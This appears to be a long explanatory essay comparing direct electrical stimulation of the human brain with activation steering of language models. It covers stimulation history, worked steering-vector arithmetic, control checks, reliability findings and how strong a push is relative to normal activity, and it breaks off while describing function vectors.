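# What human brain stimulation studies teach about reading model responses to steering

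## Brain stimulation and activation steering: how each is done and what is inferred

In direct electrical stimulation, a clinician passes a small current into the brain through electrodes on or in the tissue, usually while the patient is awake. In activation steering, a researcher adds a list of numbers to the internal state of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, while the model is producing text. Surgeons stimulate to learn which tissue they can safely remove. Researchers steer partly to change the tone or topic of what a model writes, and partly for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model and what its parts do.

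Brain stimulation and activation steering rely on much the same reasoning. Recording from a system shows which internal events accompany a behaviour, but not which of them produce it. Finding that out requires interfering with the system and seeing what changes. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, puts correlation first and interference second. But interference produces striking results long before anyone understands them. When stimulation makes a patient's hand jump, or steering makes a model start writing about weddings, it is still unclear what the result shows about the brain or the model.

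### Mapping an awake brain

In epilepsy surgery, the surgeon aims to remove the patch of cortex where the seizures start. Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience* explains that removing too little tissue may not stop the seizures, while removing too much may take away the patient's speech, sight or use of the legs. Tumour surgery raises the same problem. Because the exact layout of functions differs between people, the surgeon tests each patient's brain one site at a time while the patient does something the team can observe.

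The standard language task is naming pictures. During stimulation, a patient may hesitate, stumble, fail to answer or, more rarely, say a wrong word. *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery* (Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule surgeons apply. If the current disrupts the task, they treat the region as necessary for it and try to spare it. If several trials at a site produce no errors, they regard the region as safe to remove. In the paper's own data, 19 patients made naming errors on 14.1% of 867 trials with stimulation and 7.7% of 1,369 trials without it. At that background rate, about 67 of the 122 errors during stimulation would have happened anyway. A single error at a site is therefore weak evidence, and surgeons look for errors that repeat.

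Stimulation can also stop a behavior. *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation* (Aaronson, Martinez Del Campo et al., 2021) distinguishes positive motor responses, such as a muscle contracting in a resting arm, from negative ones, in which a patient who is moving or talking stops. Researchers still dispute whether the current causes a negative response by disrupting a circuit or by activating one that normally inhibits movement.

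Surgeons can do all this during the operation with a handheld probe, or over several days through electrodes that they have implanted beforehand. According to *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography*, the operating room gives more freedom in choosing sites but little time and a patient of limited stamina, while implanted electrodes fix the sites in advance and allow longer, repeated sessions. A detailed account of the implanted kind comes from Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, who stimulated 660 sites in and around the cingulate cortex, on the inner faces of the two hemispheres, in 63 people with epilepsy. For the operating room, Alexandratou, Sefcikova and colleagues (2025), in *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, pooled 21 studies and 954 patients, nearly all of them mapped during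 surgery. Typical settings look like this:

| Setting | Pulses per second | Pulse width | Current | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld probe during surgery | 60 | 1 ms | mostly 1–8 mA | 1–4 s | Alexandratou and colleagues; duration from Aaronson and colleagues |
| Implanted electrodes, Stanford | 50 | 0.2 ms | typically 2–10 mA | 1–2 s | Lyu and colleagues |
| Implanted electrodes, French guidelines | 50 | 0.5–1 ms | 0.5–5 mA | 3–8 s | *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography* |

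The strength of stimulation depends on pulse duration as well as current. At equal current, a 1 ms pulse delivers five times the charge of a 0.2 ms pulse.

In the Stanford procedure, the patient describes any experience right after stimulation, and the clinicians note movements and changes of expression. Equipment logs the settings of every trial, and a camera films the session. Later, independent transcribers check the bedside notes against the film, and at least two additional raters, who do not know the study's hypotheses, classify the responses. The team also runs sham trials, in which the patient expects stimulation but no current flows.

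Patients report simple effects, such as a sensation or movement in one part of the body, and strange ones, such as floating in space or a sense of foreboding together with a feeling of being able to handle whatever is coming. Lyu and colleagues call a site responsive if stimulating it changed what the patient felt or experienced. Adding up the categories they report, about 36% of their sites were responsive. The rest were silent, though some were only millimetres from a responsive site. Other studies define "responsive" more broadly. An earlier Stanford atlas, as Scientific American describes it, also counted sites where an observer could see a muscle twitch or hear speech break down.

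### From dogs to implanted electrodes

The method began with animals. *A Brief History of Cerebellar Neurostimulation* recounts how, in 1870, the German physiologists Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig opened the skulls of dogs and applied brief pulses from a battery through platinum wires. Pulses to the front part of the cortex moved the dog's muscles, and different spots moved different parts of the body. *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity* quotes a translation of their conclusion that "certainly individual mental functions, probably all" depend on circumscribed centres in the cortex. Muscle movements were weak evidence for such a general claim about mental functions, although localisation turned out to be broadly right for movement.

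Four years later the physician Roberts Bartholow tried it on a woman in Cincinnati whose cancer had eroded through her skull. According to a digest of his report in the September 1874 *Monthly Summary* of a medical journal, he pushed needles through the membrane around the brain and into the brain itself. A weak current caused contractions and painful tingling on the opposite side of her body. When Bartholow increased the current, she convulsed, frothed at the mouth and fell into a coma. She died before the next planned experiment. He blamed the cancer but conceded that even fine needles do harm, in a passage reprinted in W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*. Experimenters of the period could judge a current's intensity only roughly, by how it felt on their own tongues, according to Aaronson and colleagues.

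The American neurosurgeon Harvey Cushing was stimulating anaesthetised patients by 1902, and by 1909 he had published a map from patients who were awake and could tell him what they felt. Wilder Penfield made the method systematic in Montreal from the 1930s. Many people with epilepsy have an aura, a sensation that warns of a seizure. Penfield exposed the brain under local anaesthetic, searched for a spot where current reproduced the patient's aura, and removed the tissue there unless it lay close to a language area. During the search he also stimulated a lot of healthy cortex. Patients felt tingling, saw flashes and heard clicks. One heard a Beethoven symphony so clearly that he accused Penfield of turning on a radio. A few relived what seemed to be scenes from their past, which Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, suspects were false memories.

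Penfield combined the results from hundreds of patients into maps, half a century before brain scanners produced anything comparable (Fox 2020, *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*). Because his patients were awake, he could ask what they felt, whereas earlier physiologists who stimulated monkeys could only guess whether the animal felt anything (*A little history goes a long way*). His long trains of 50 to 60 pulses per second are still the surgical standard. Mapping through electrodes implanted deep in the brain for epilepsy dates from the mid-1960s (George, Ojemann and colleagues 2020, *Stimulation Mapping Using Stereoelectroencephalography*), and much of the recent evidence on subjective experience comes from patients with these implants.

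### Steering a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the model represents each one as a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does a calculation using a token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's vector. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per token.

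A site in a model is therefore a layer and a token position. The researcher adds a steering vector there. Nobody assigned meanings to the 1,600 numbers, so researchers usually find a useful vector by comparison. They run the model on texts with some property and on texts without it, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose that an activation had three numbers instead of 1,600. Two texts about weddings give (2, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 3), which average to (3, 1, 2). Two texts about other things give (0, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 0), which average to (1, 2, 0). The difference is the steering vector:

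v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 2, 0) = (2, −1, 2)

To steer, the researcher takes the activation h that the model has reached on some new text and replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. If h is (4, 4, 2) and α is 1, the result is (6, 3, 4). If α is 4, it is (12, 0, 10). The usual way to compare a push with what was there before is the norm, the length of a vector: square the numbers, add them up and take the square root. The norm of h is 6 and that of v is 3, so at α = 1 the push is half as long as the activation it lands on, and at α = 4 it is twice as long. The model then carries on from h′ as if its own earlier layers had produced it.

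In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used an even simpler method, with a single pair of prompts and no averaging. They ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference and added it while the model processed a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered. In a larger test, they subtracted the activations for a blank from those for "weddings" and had the model complete "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times for each layer at which they added the resulting vector. At the best layer, the sixth, more than 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. The effect was weaker when they added the vector at later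 layers.

How well a steering vector works can depend strongly on which text and token positions supply the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only this choice. They took some vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for a behaviour, such as filling an answer with emoji, and others from the average over finished answers that already displayed the behaviour. An output counted as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still readable. Across three models and four families of tasks, vectors from the end of the prompt succeeded 47.6% of the time and vectors from finished answers 19.8%. Both figures use the best layers and strengths found in a search, so an arbitrary layer and strength would probably do worse.

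### Five claims that a result may support

"Stimulating here does X" and "this vector controls X" are loose statements, and people use them for at least five different claims. They run from the least demanding to the most demanding:

1. The push changed the behaviour. This needs a comparison with the same system without the push: sham trials for a patient, unsteered runs for a model. The wedding test, with its 90% against 2%, supports a claim of this kind.
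2. This direction in particular did it. A big enough disturbance of any sort may change what a model writes, so the researcher also has to add other vectors of the same norm at the same site and show that they do not have the same effect. A surgeon has no direction to choose. The nearest equivalent is to show that the effect depends on stimulating this site, and that a jolt elsewhere does not produce it.
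3. This place does the work. Current spreads along nerve fibres, and a changed activation feeds into every later layer, so the decisive step may happen far from the site. Here the evidence has to come from tracing the effect. In a model one tool is patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run of the same model.
4. The system normally uses it. A push can bring about a behaviour by a route that the system never takes when left alone. The researcher has to show that the site or direction is active when the behaviour occurs naturally, and that the behaviour suffers without it. Removing a component or direction from a model to see what is lost is ablation, the counterpart of surgical removal. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives this as the reason why lesion studies keep their authority in neuroscience: they indicate that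 an element is necessary.
5. The subject's account of it is true. A patient may explain why she moved, and a model may write that it noticed an unusual thought. To check this, the researcher needs evidence about the internal event that does not come from the account, and evidence that the event is what shaped the words.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not, and more evidence for an early claim does not make up for missing evidence for a later one. Ten thousand more wedding completions would make it more certain that the vector changes the text, but would not show whether GPT-2-XL relies on that direction when it writes about weddings without steering. The truth of an account comes last because it is the hardest to check, although it does not logically require all the other claims. A patient who says that the surgeon moved her hand is right even if nobody knows which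 tissue produced the movement.

The surgeon's rule skips most of this and goes directly from "current here disrupted naming" to "this region is necessary for naming". That is defensible when a surgeon has limited time to decide where to cut and the patient's speech is at stake. Someone interpreting a steering result doesn't face that pressure and has no reason to take the same shortcut.

### Where the procedures differ

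The most important difference is that electrical current has no content, whereas a researcher picks a steering vector for its content. Scientific American estimates that an electrode pair of the usual size alters the excitability of a million or more nerve cells, and Aaronson and colleagues quote a description of the target as "an unknown number and unknown kinds of cells at unknown locations". When Penfield's patient heard Beethoven, the music must have come from the patient, because the current contained none. If a model writes about weddings after a researcher adds a wedding vector, the topic came from outside, so its appearance is weak evidence about what the model would have done by itself. A vector's label is also only the researcher's description of the examples used to make it, and the results of Ye and colleagues show that two vectors with the same label can behave quite differently.

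Experiments are far easier to repeat on a model than on a brain. A researcher can restart a model from an identical state, fix the random numbers used to choose tokens, and change only the vector. A surgeon can't do this with a patient, and Belkhir and colleagues note that the same current at the same site, in the same patient doing the same task, will often cause an error on one trial and none on the next. The researcher can also save every activation. For GPT-2-XL that is 76,800 numbers per token in the residual stream alone, whereas the Stanford team recorded from about 147 channels per patient when it traced how single pulses spread. Saving all the numbers doesn't reveal what they mean, but it makes several of the checks above possible that in a brain are slow, dangerous or impossible.

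Surgeons don't open healthy people's skulls just to map their brains, so the subjects of these studies are patients. In the surgical studies that Alexandratou and colleagues pooled, 82.4% of the patients had a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing tumour, and functions can shift to other tissue around a tumour. The patients with implanted electrodes have epilepsy that drugs do not control, and doctors choose where to put the electrodes based on clinical need. Lyu and colleagues point out that most of their sites looked normal on scans and lay outside the zone where seizures began, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Models have no illness to allow for, but steering results differ between them. In the first comparison that Ye and colleagues ran, the best vectors came from the end of the prompt, and these succeeded 58.6% of the time in Google's Gemma and 33.6% in Meta's Llama.

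Finally, patients and models learned to talk about themselves in different ways. A patient who reports tingling learned the word from other people, but has also felt tingling and had years to match the word to the feeling. A language model learned from human-written text, which includes many descriptions of thoughts, urges and sensations. It can therefore produce a fluent first-person report whether or not the report matches anything in its activations. This matters most for concept injection, in which a researcher steers a model with the vector of a known concept while asking it about its internal state, because training on such text would by itself be expected to produce a plausible answer.

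## Checking that the stimulation or the vector caused the effect

A patient who feels a tingle while the current is on might have felt it anyway. She is lying in a hospital bed with electrodes in her brain, and every 10 to 20 seconds someone asks her whether she noticed anything. Lyu and colleagues therefore threw out a report from their 660 sites if any of these four things was true of it:

- It came during a seizure or an after-discharge, which is abnormal rhythmic firing that the current sets off and that continues after the current stops. Such firing can spread, so the feeling may come from tissue far away, and it would be wrong to credit the stimulated site.
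- It did not recur when the team stimulated the site again. People have itches and stray thoughts all day, and now and then one will coincide with the current.
- It did not grow as the current went up and shrink as it went down. A patient who describes the same tingle at 2 mA and at 8 mA may be describing something that has nothing to do with the current.
- It also turned up in a sham trial. In that case, expecting an effect was enough to produce the report.

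The paper lists 3 sham reports in 1,837 trials. That total works out at 2.8 trials per site, which suggests that it includes both real and sham trials. So 3 in 1,837 is probably not the false-alarm rate, which depends on how many of the trials were sham.

An earlier study from the same hospital, *Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain*, does give a rate of false reports. Fox and Parvizi collected 159 sham trials in 44 patients, in which the experimenter adjusted the settings, pressed the usual buttons and asked the usual questions without delivering any current. Patients reported an effect in 11 trials (6.9%), and no patient did so more than once. None of the false reports was elaborate, so expectation is a better explanation for a tingle than for a sense of floating in space.

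If false reports arose independently at that rate, two in a row at one site would happen about once in 210 pairs of trials. Repeating a trial is therefore an easy and strong check, although the reports were not quite independent. Two patients who had just smelled something during real stimulation reported a similar smell in the sham trial that followed, and another patient's false report came straight after a mild seizure. A lingering effect can make a false report repeat if the trials follow each other too closely.

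All four rules leave open whether stimulating another site would have had the same effect. Silent sites, where stimulation produces no response, provide some evidence that it would not. In *Unveiling Functional Architecture of Human Thalamus*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) stimulated 138 contacts in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in 52 patients. 57 of the contacts were silent, although the current there averaged 6.70 mA. The others responded at an average of 2.93 mA. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) studied the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. At its front end, 81 of 93 electrodes were silent, although silent sites in the insula received as much current as responsive ones.

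### The same current on another day

Real effects can fail these tests too. *Evoking artificial speech perception through invasive brain stimulation for brain-computer interfaces* (Hong, Ryun and Chung, 2024) reports that stimulating a given area doesn't always produce the same response, though researchers often assume it does. Identical settings in the same area may give one patient a complex hallucination, stop another from speaking and do nothing to a third. Even in one patient, the same site can produce different perceptions at different times.

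Hong and colleagues list several likely reasons besides differences in brain layout. The excitability of a patch of cortex rises and falls with slow rhythms, so the timing of the current matters. Single neurons respond to combinations of things, and what they contribute may depend on what the patient is doing. A small shift towards white matter also changes how far the effect travels. Lyu and colleagues add that what patients report also depends on their attention, command of words and willingness to talk about inner states.

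So the repetition rule can miss real effects. Suppose that stimulating a site produces a feeling on only 60% of trials. A team that requires the feeling on both of two trials will accept the site 36% of the time and dismiss it otherwise. The rules therefore give much better grounds for believing that a site has an effect than for concluding that it has none.

### The same checks on a model

Each of these checks has a counterpart in steering:

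| Check in a patient | Check in a model | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sham trials | Unsteered runs on the same prompts | The prompt alone produces the behaviour |
| Repeated stimulation | Many sampled answers to many prompts | A lucky draw of tokens |
| More and less current | A curve over several steering strengths | An effect at a single hand-picked strength |
| No seizure or after-discharge | Scores for fluency and for answering the question | A broken model that happens to produce the target words |
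| Same current at another site | Random and unrelated vectors of equal norm | A disturbance that any push would cause |

Unsteered runs are easier to do properly than sham trials because nobody has to pretend to stimulate. They do have to use the same prompt as the steered runs, especially when the prompt mentions the behaviour, because a model that tends to answer yes will report an injected thought whether or not there is one. Steering, like brain stimulation, can have lingering effects. Words that a model wrote under steering stay in the conversation and keep influencing the model after the researcher removes the vector, so an unsteered run should start from a fresh conversation.

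If the researcher fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, so a hundred repeats provide no more evidence than one. The researcher can change the random numbers to check whether the effect depends on chance in the sampling, and change the prompts to check whether it depends on the wording, which is the harder test to pass.

For strength and coherence, a useful model is the benchmark of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They steered two of Google's small Gemma models towards 500 concepts, with 14 strengths for each. A second language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it incorporated the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

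score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that just repeats "wedding" until it runs out of room might get 2, 0 and 0. Its ordinary average would be 0.67, but its harmonic mean is 0. Wu and colleagues also chose the best strength for each concept on five instructions and scored it on five others. Without that split, a researcher who tries 14 strengths and reports the best one is partly reporting luck.

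The curves show that the surgeons' third rule needs changing before anyone applies it to models. With every method, answers became less relevant to the instruction as strength increased. When the vector was added to an earlier layer, the concept became more prominent and then faded. A real steering effect therefore needn't keep growing with strength, but the behaviour should increase over some range of strengths where the answers still make sense.

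The last row of the table is the test of direction from the list of five claims. If the steering vector's direction were no better than a random one, it would produce more of the behaviour than all of 99 random vectors of equal length only about one time in a hundred.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control, though. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded activations of 4,096 numbers from a Llama model on 200 prompts and found appreciable variation along only about 60 directions. (With 200 prompts they could not have found many more than 200.) A random vector will lie almost entirely outside those 60 directions, so adding it produces activations that seldom occur normally, and the later layers may respond to it weakly for that reason alone. A stricter control is a vector for an unrelated concept, made by the same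 method and scaled to the same norm. If a vector for "volcanoes" makes a model refuse requests as often as the supposed refusal vector does, we can learn little about the refusal vector from those refusals.

### Why a vector that works may not be the vector for its label

A small calculation shows why the wedding vector could pass every check even if the model doesn't represent weddings along that direction.

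Take the three-number activation used earlier, h = (4, 4, 2), and the steering vector v = (2, −1, 2). Let the later layers do something very simple, namely compute one score for the word "bride" and one for "meeting":

bride = h₁ + h₂ + h₃
meeting = h₁ − h₂ − h₃

Without steering, the scores are 10 and −2. Adding v gives (6, 3, 4), with scores of 13 and −1. Adding a different vector, w = (2, 2, −1), gives (6, 6, 1), and the scores are again 13 and −1.

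Both vectors have a norm of 3, and they are at right angles, since multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Yet their effects on the output are identical at every strength and from every starting activation, because both scores depend on the second and third numbers only through their sum. The only difference between v and w is that 3 units move from one of these numbers to the other, which leaves the sum the same.

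Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a general version. For a small push αv, the change in a model's output scores is approximately αJv, where J is a table of how much each score changes per unit change in each number of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some direction n, then J(v + cn) = Jv for any number c, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. In the example, n is (0, 1, −1) and w is v + 3n.

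The argument is sound under its assumptions, but real models don't fully meet them. The formula is an approximation that gets worse as the steering gets stronger. J also differs between prompts, so a direction n that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, while the proof assumes that a single n works for every prompt. It is still an open question whether two quite different vectors ever have exactly the same effect in a full-sized model.

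Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker evidence than their paper's conclusions suggest. They steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, with and without an extra random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the answers to 100 new prompts. Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat anything under 0.2 as negligible. But the extra vector had a length of 1, while the steering vector kept the length the averaging had given it. If the steering vector was much longer, the test shows only that changing its direction slightly has little effect. In a further test with the same kind of comparison, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

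An appendix uses an extra vector as long as the steering vector and measures the raw scores for the next token. The extra vector shifted these scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had, so the outputs were plainly different. Venkatesh and Kurapath find it reassuring that this shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the steered scores and those under a random vector of equal length. But two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 lengths apart, so the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if every direction affected the output equally. The ratios for Qwen are close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73.

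Vectors that point in quite different directions can still get similar scores for the same trait. This is a more modest result, but it is enough to make labels doubtful. Venkatesh and Kurapath built a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite) ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d between their effects stayed below 0.27. Two vectors that both did very little would also score alike, so this comparison should include the unsteered score. Braun (2026) provides better evidence in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which used seven types of prompt to make vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors had distinct directions but worked about equally well.

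A steering vector's label can also mislead for a simpler reason. The vector is a difference, so it depends on the texts the researcher subtracts as much as on the concept in the label. In the example above, the wedding texts averaged (3, 1, 2) and the other texts (1, 2, 0), which gave (2, −1, 2). If the comparison texts had been about funerals, with an average of (3, 2, 1), the difference would have been (0, −1, 1). This vector would also be labelled "weddings", but anything that weddings and funerals share, such as families, flowers and formal clothes, would have cancelled out.

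Concept injection has the same weakness. To build a vector, researchers typically ask a model to tell them about a word, record the activation just before it answers, and subtract the average activation for a list of other words. If the model reports a thought about the word after they inject the vector, the list may have contributed to the result. Researchers can check this by rebuilding the vector with a different list. If the effect disappears, it came from the contrast with the first list, not from the word itself. If it persists, they can look for what the two vectors have in common. A long, varied list should make the vector more stable, although researchers still have to choose the words.

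The source text and token that Ye and colleagues used to build a vector greatly affected how well it steered, and they also affect what the vector's label means. When the source text contained only a prompt, averaging over all its tokens instead of reading the last one lowered the success rate by about 14 points, to 33.3%. When the text also contained a finished answer, averaging did better, with a success rate of 42.6% against 24.8% for the last token. Their explanation is that the most useful activations come from the moment when a model is about to produce the behaviour. If so, a vector labelled "emoji" might represent either "emoji come next" or "emoji have appeared", and only the first is much use for steering. They got cleaner vectors by also subtracting the activation for the same closing text without the instruction or examples before it, which removes traces of the chat format and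 the question.

### How reliably steering works from prompt to prompt

Early demonstrations mostly reported average effects, which hid how much the effects varied. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that steering depended heavily on the behaviour and the dataset, that some behaviours hardly responded, and that vectors often failed when the prompts changed. On some prompts, steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

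Braun followed this up by testing steering on Llama 2, a 2023 model, with 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size from question to question and was unreliable for many of the behaviours. For those behaviours, an average shift in the intended direction poorly predicts how the vector will affect the next question.

Braun also found that a vector works more reliably when the differences between the paired examples behind it point the same way, which can be checked before any steering. In the wedding example, the two differences are (2, −1, 1) and (2, −1, 3), and their cosines with their average, the steering vector, are 0.95 and 0.98. Low values would mean that the examples have no common direction and that the average describes none of them well. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for positive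 and negative examples were clearly separated along the vector.

Open-ended writing is harder to steer than a choice between two answers. On the 0-to-2 scale of *AxBench*, vectors made by subtracting averages scored 0.239, about what a method would get if one answer in eight were perfect and the rest scored zero. The best steering method, which learned its vectors by training, scored 0.543. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and it did much better on the larger of the two models, where the subtracted averages barely improved.

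Some of the failures may have come from wrong labels. *AxBench* also tested sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into thousands of candidate directions, which other software then labels. These scored just 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used examples to choose and label the directions. On the same benchmark, they came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of retraining that had scored 0.615 for Wu and colleagues. So a vector that fails under one label may do well under a better one, and even a vector that succeeds may be mislabelled.

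Even a vector that reliably adds its concept to a model's answers can do damage that doesn't show up in a fluency score for short answers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested steering on multi-step school maths problems. The largest of its three models got 97% right without steering, 93.4% when the prompt asked for a concept to be included, and 6.6% with one kind of trained steering vector. The same kind of vector cut its score on multiple-choice questions from 74% to 41.1%, a smaller drop, but a model can get some of those right by guessing.

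## Comparing the strength of the push with normal activity

A push can pass every test of whether it caused a response and still be far stronger than any activity the system produces by itself. The response then shows how the brain or model reacts to an extreme disturbance, which may differ from how it normally works. Comparing the push with normal activity takes only simple arithmetic in a model, but it is much harder in a brain because electrical current differs from natural activity in pattern as well as amount.

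### What current does to tissue

Nerve cells send their output along thin fibres called axons. According to *Selective recruitment of cortical neurons by electrical stimulation*, a small current inside the cortex acts directly on the axon where it leaves the cell and at the gaps in its insulating sheath. Both places are rich in sodium channels, the pores that start a nerve impulse. An axon that merely passes the electrode also has these gaps, so the current can activate it even if its cell is far away. In imaging experiments in animals, weak currents activated a sparse scatter of cells, some of them millimetres from the electrode, probably because the current had reached their axons near the electrode's tip.

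The cells that fire together during stimulation are therefore the ones whose axons happen to run near the electrode. In normal activity, cells fire together because of their connections and what the animal is doing, and they don't all restart at the same instant 50 or 60 times a second.

Each pulse also suppresses activity. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) sent single pulses of 5 to 50 microamps through one electrode at a time in the motor cortex of three macaques. Neurons all over the electrode grid fired within 12 milliseconds and were then usually inhibited for up to 150 milliseconds. Stronger pulses made firing more likely and the inhibition longer. At the surgical rate of 50 pulses per second, a new pulse comes every 20 milliseconds. If human tissue reacts in the same way, up to seven more pulses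 arrive before the inhibition from the first has worn off. This overlap of excitation and inhibition would help explain why researchers still disagree about how current stops a movement.

Human tissue may react differently, though. A surgeon's 5 mA is a hundred times the strongest current that Yun and colleagues used. In *Direct electrical stimulation of human cortex*, Borchers, Himmelbach and colleagues (2012) questioned whether the method deserves its reputation as the gold standard for mapping brain functions. Winawer and Parvizi (2016) cite that paper in *Linking Electrical Stimulation of Human Primary Visual Cortex* when they warn that nobody knows how well animal results carry over to patients, since electrode diameter, impedance and current typically differ about a thousandfold between the two.

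Winawer and Parvizi measured the spread in four patients with electrodes on the primary visual cortex, where each spot handles one small region of the visual field. Current there makes a patient see a flash of light. The patients drew the outline of each flash on a screen, and the researchers used a map of each patient's visual cortex to convert the outline into an area of tissue. The area grew with the charge delivered, although each additional unit of charge added less area than the one before. At settings within the normal clinical range, the area reached about 1 cm², extending well beyond the edge of the electrode.

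The patients also rated the intensity of some flashes from 0 to 10. Below 10 microcoulombs of total charge, every rating was 1 or 2, and above 100 microcoulombs, every rating was 9 or 10. In between, ratings ran from 1 to 9. A typical Stanford setting falls in this unpredictable range. A 5 mA pulse lasting 0.2 milliseconds delivers 1 microcoulomb, so one second at 50 pulses per second delivers 50 microcoulombs. Even for a flash of light, strength is not a single quantity, because the affected area depended on both the charge per pulse and the pulse rate, while the ratings depended systematically only on the rate.

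### Crude input and organised responses

Winawer and Parvizi recorded how each site responded to ordinary images to find the part of the visual field it normally handled. At four of the five sites, the flashes produced by stimulation overlapped well with that region. The fifth site's region was hard to measure because it was so close to the centre of gaze. An abnormal burst of activity could therefore still produce a sensation in the place that normal activity at the site would have indicated.

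Stimulation can produce even better organised movements. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado describes stimulating a monkey's thalamus by radio while it was picking at food. The monkey got up, walked around the cage at about a metre per second without bumping into the walls or the other monkeys, and sat down again when the current stopped. The pulses contained no instructions for coordinating four legs or avoiding a wall. Delgado concluded that stimulation activates existing mechanisms for organising movement but cannot replace them. Later work on macaques supports this conclusion. Stimulating the motor cortex moved the hand towards particular postures, and the muscle activity combined a few basic patterns that the animals also use when they reach and grasp without stimulation.

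A coordinated response to stimulation is a good reply to the complaint that current is too crude to teach anyone about the brain. It is evidence that an organised circuit exists and that current at the stimulated site can reach it, but not that the site normally starts that circuit or that the circuit ran at anything like its normal strength.

Delgado's experiments on a cat show how much the strength matters. He stimulated the motor cortex on the right side of its brain, which made its left hind leg flex:

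| Current | Cat standing | Cat moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mA | Leg rises barely off the ground | No effect while walking |
| 1.5 mA | Leg rises about 4 cm | No effect while jumping off a table towards food |
| 1.8 mA | Leg flexes fully | Not described |
| 2 mA | Not described | Leg flexes in mid-jump and the cat lands badly |

The standing cat lowered its head, raised its pelvis and shifted its weight to balance on three legs, and it kept purring. When someone held the fourth leg down, the cat stopped purring and struggled. Delgado took this as a sign that the current had also produced a desire to move, but the cat may just have disliked having its leg held.

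The current needed to move the leg depended on what the cat was already doing. An experimenter who tested only jumps would have concluded at 1.5 mA that stimulating the site did nothing, and at 2 mA would have learned mostly that enough current ruins a landing. Similarly, a steering strength chosen on short, neutral prompts may do nothing when a prompt strongly favors the opposite behavior, and a strength that overcomes such a prompt may ruin the model's answer.

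Delgado described the result as a combination of the evoked movement and the animal's own. In *Hijacking cortical motor output with repetitive microstimulation* (2011), Griffin, Hudson and colleagues argued from experiments on monkeys that rapid stimulation blocks the motor cortex's natural output and replaces it with output of its own. Which happens may depend on the strength and rate of the pulses.

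Steering adds a vector to an activation, but a long enough vector also shrinks the contribution of the original activation, because most current language models rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. In the earlier example, steering at α = 4 turned (4, 4, 2) into (12, 0, 10), which lengthened the activation from 6 to 15.6. After rescaling, the original activation's contribution is only 6/15.6, or 38%, of what it would be without steering.

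### A vector 77 times as long as the natural change

Comparing a steering vector with natural activity requires knowing how the activation would have changed if the model had taken up the behaviour without steering. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this change with pairs of prompts. The correct prompt in each pair gives ten examples of a task, such as dog → perro and cat → gato, and then a new word to translate. The shuffled prompt has the same words and the same final question but mismatches the examples and answers, as in dog → gato and cat → perro. The natural change is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, just before the model answers.

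The steering vector was a function vector. To make one, researchers shuffle a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then look for the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, whose output helps most when inserted into a run on a shuffled prompt. They average those heads' output over many correct prompts (45 here), scale the result by a multiplier, and add it while the model processes a shuffled prompt. If steering works, the model does the task despite the shuffled examples.

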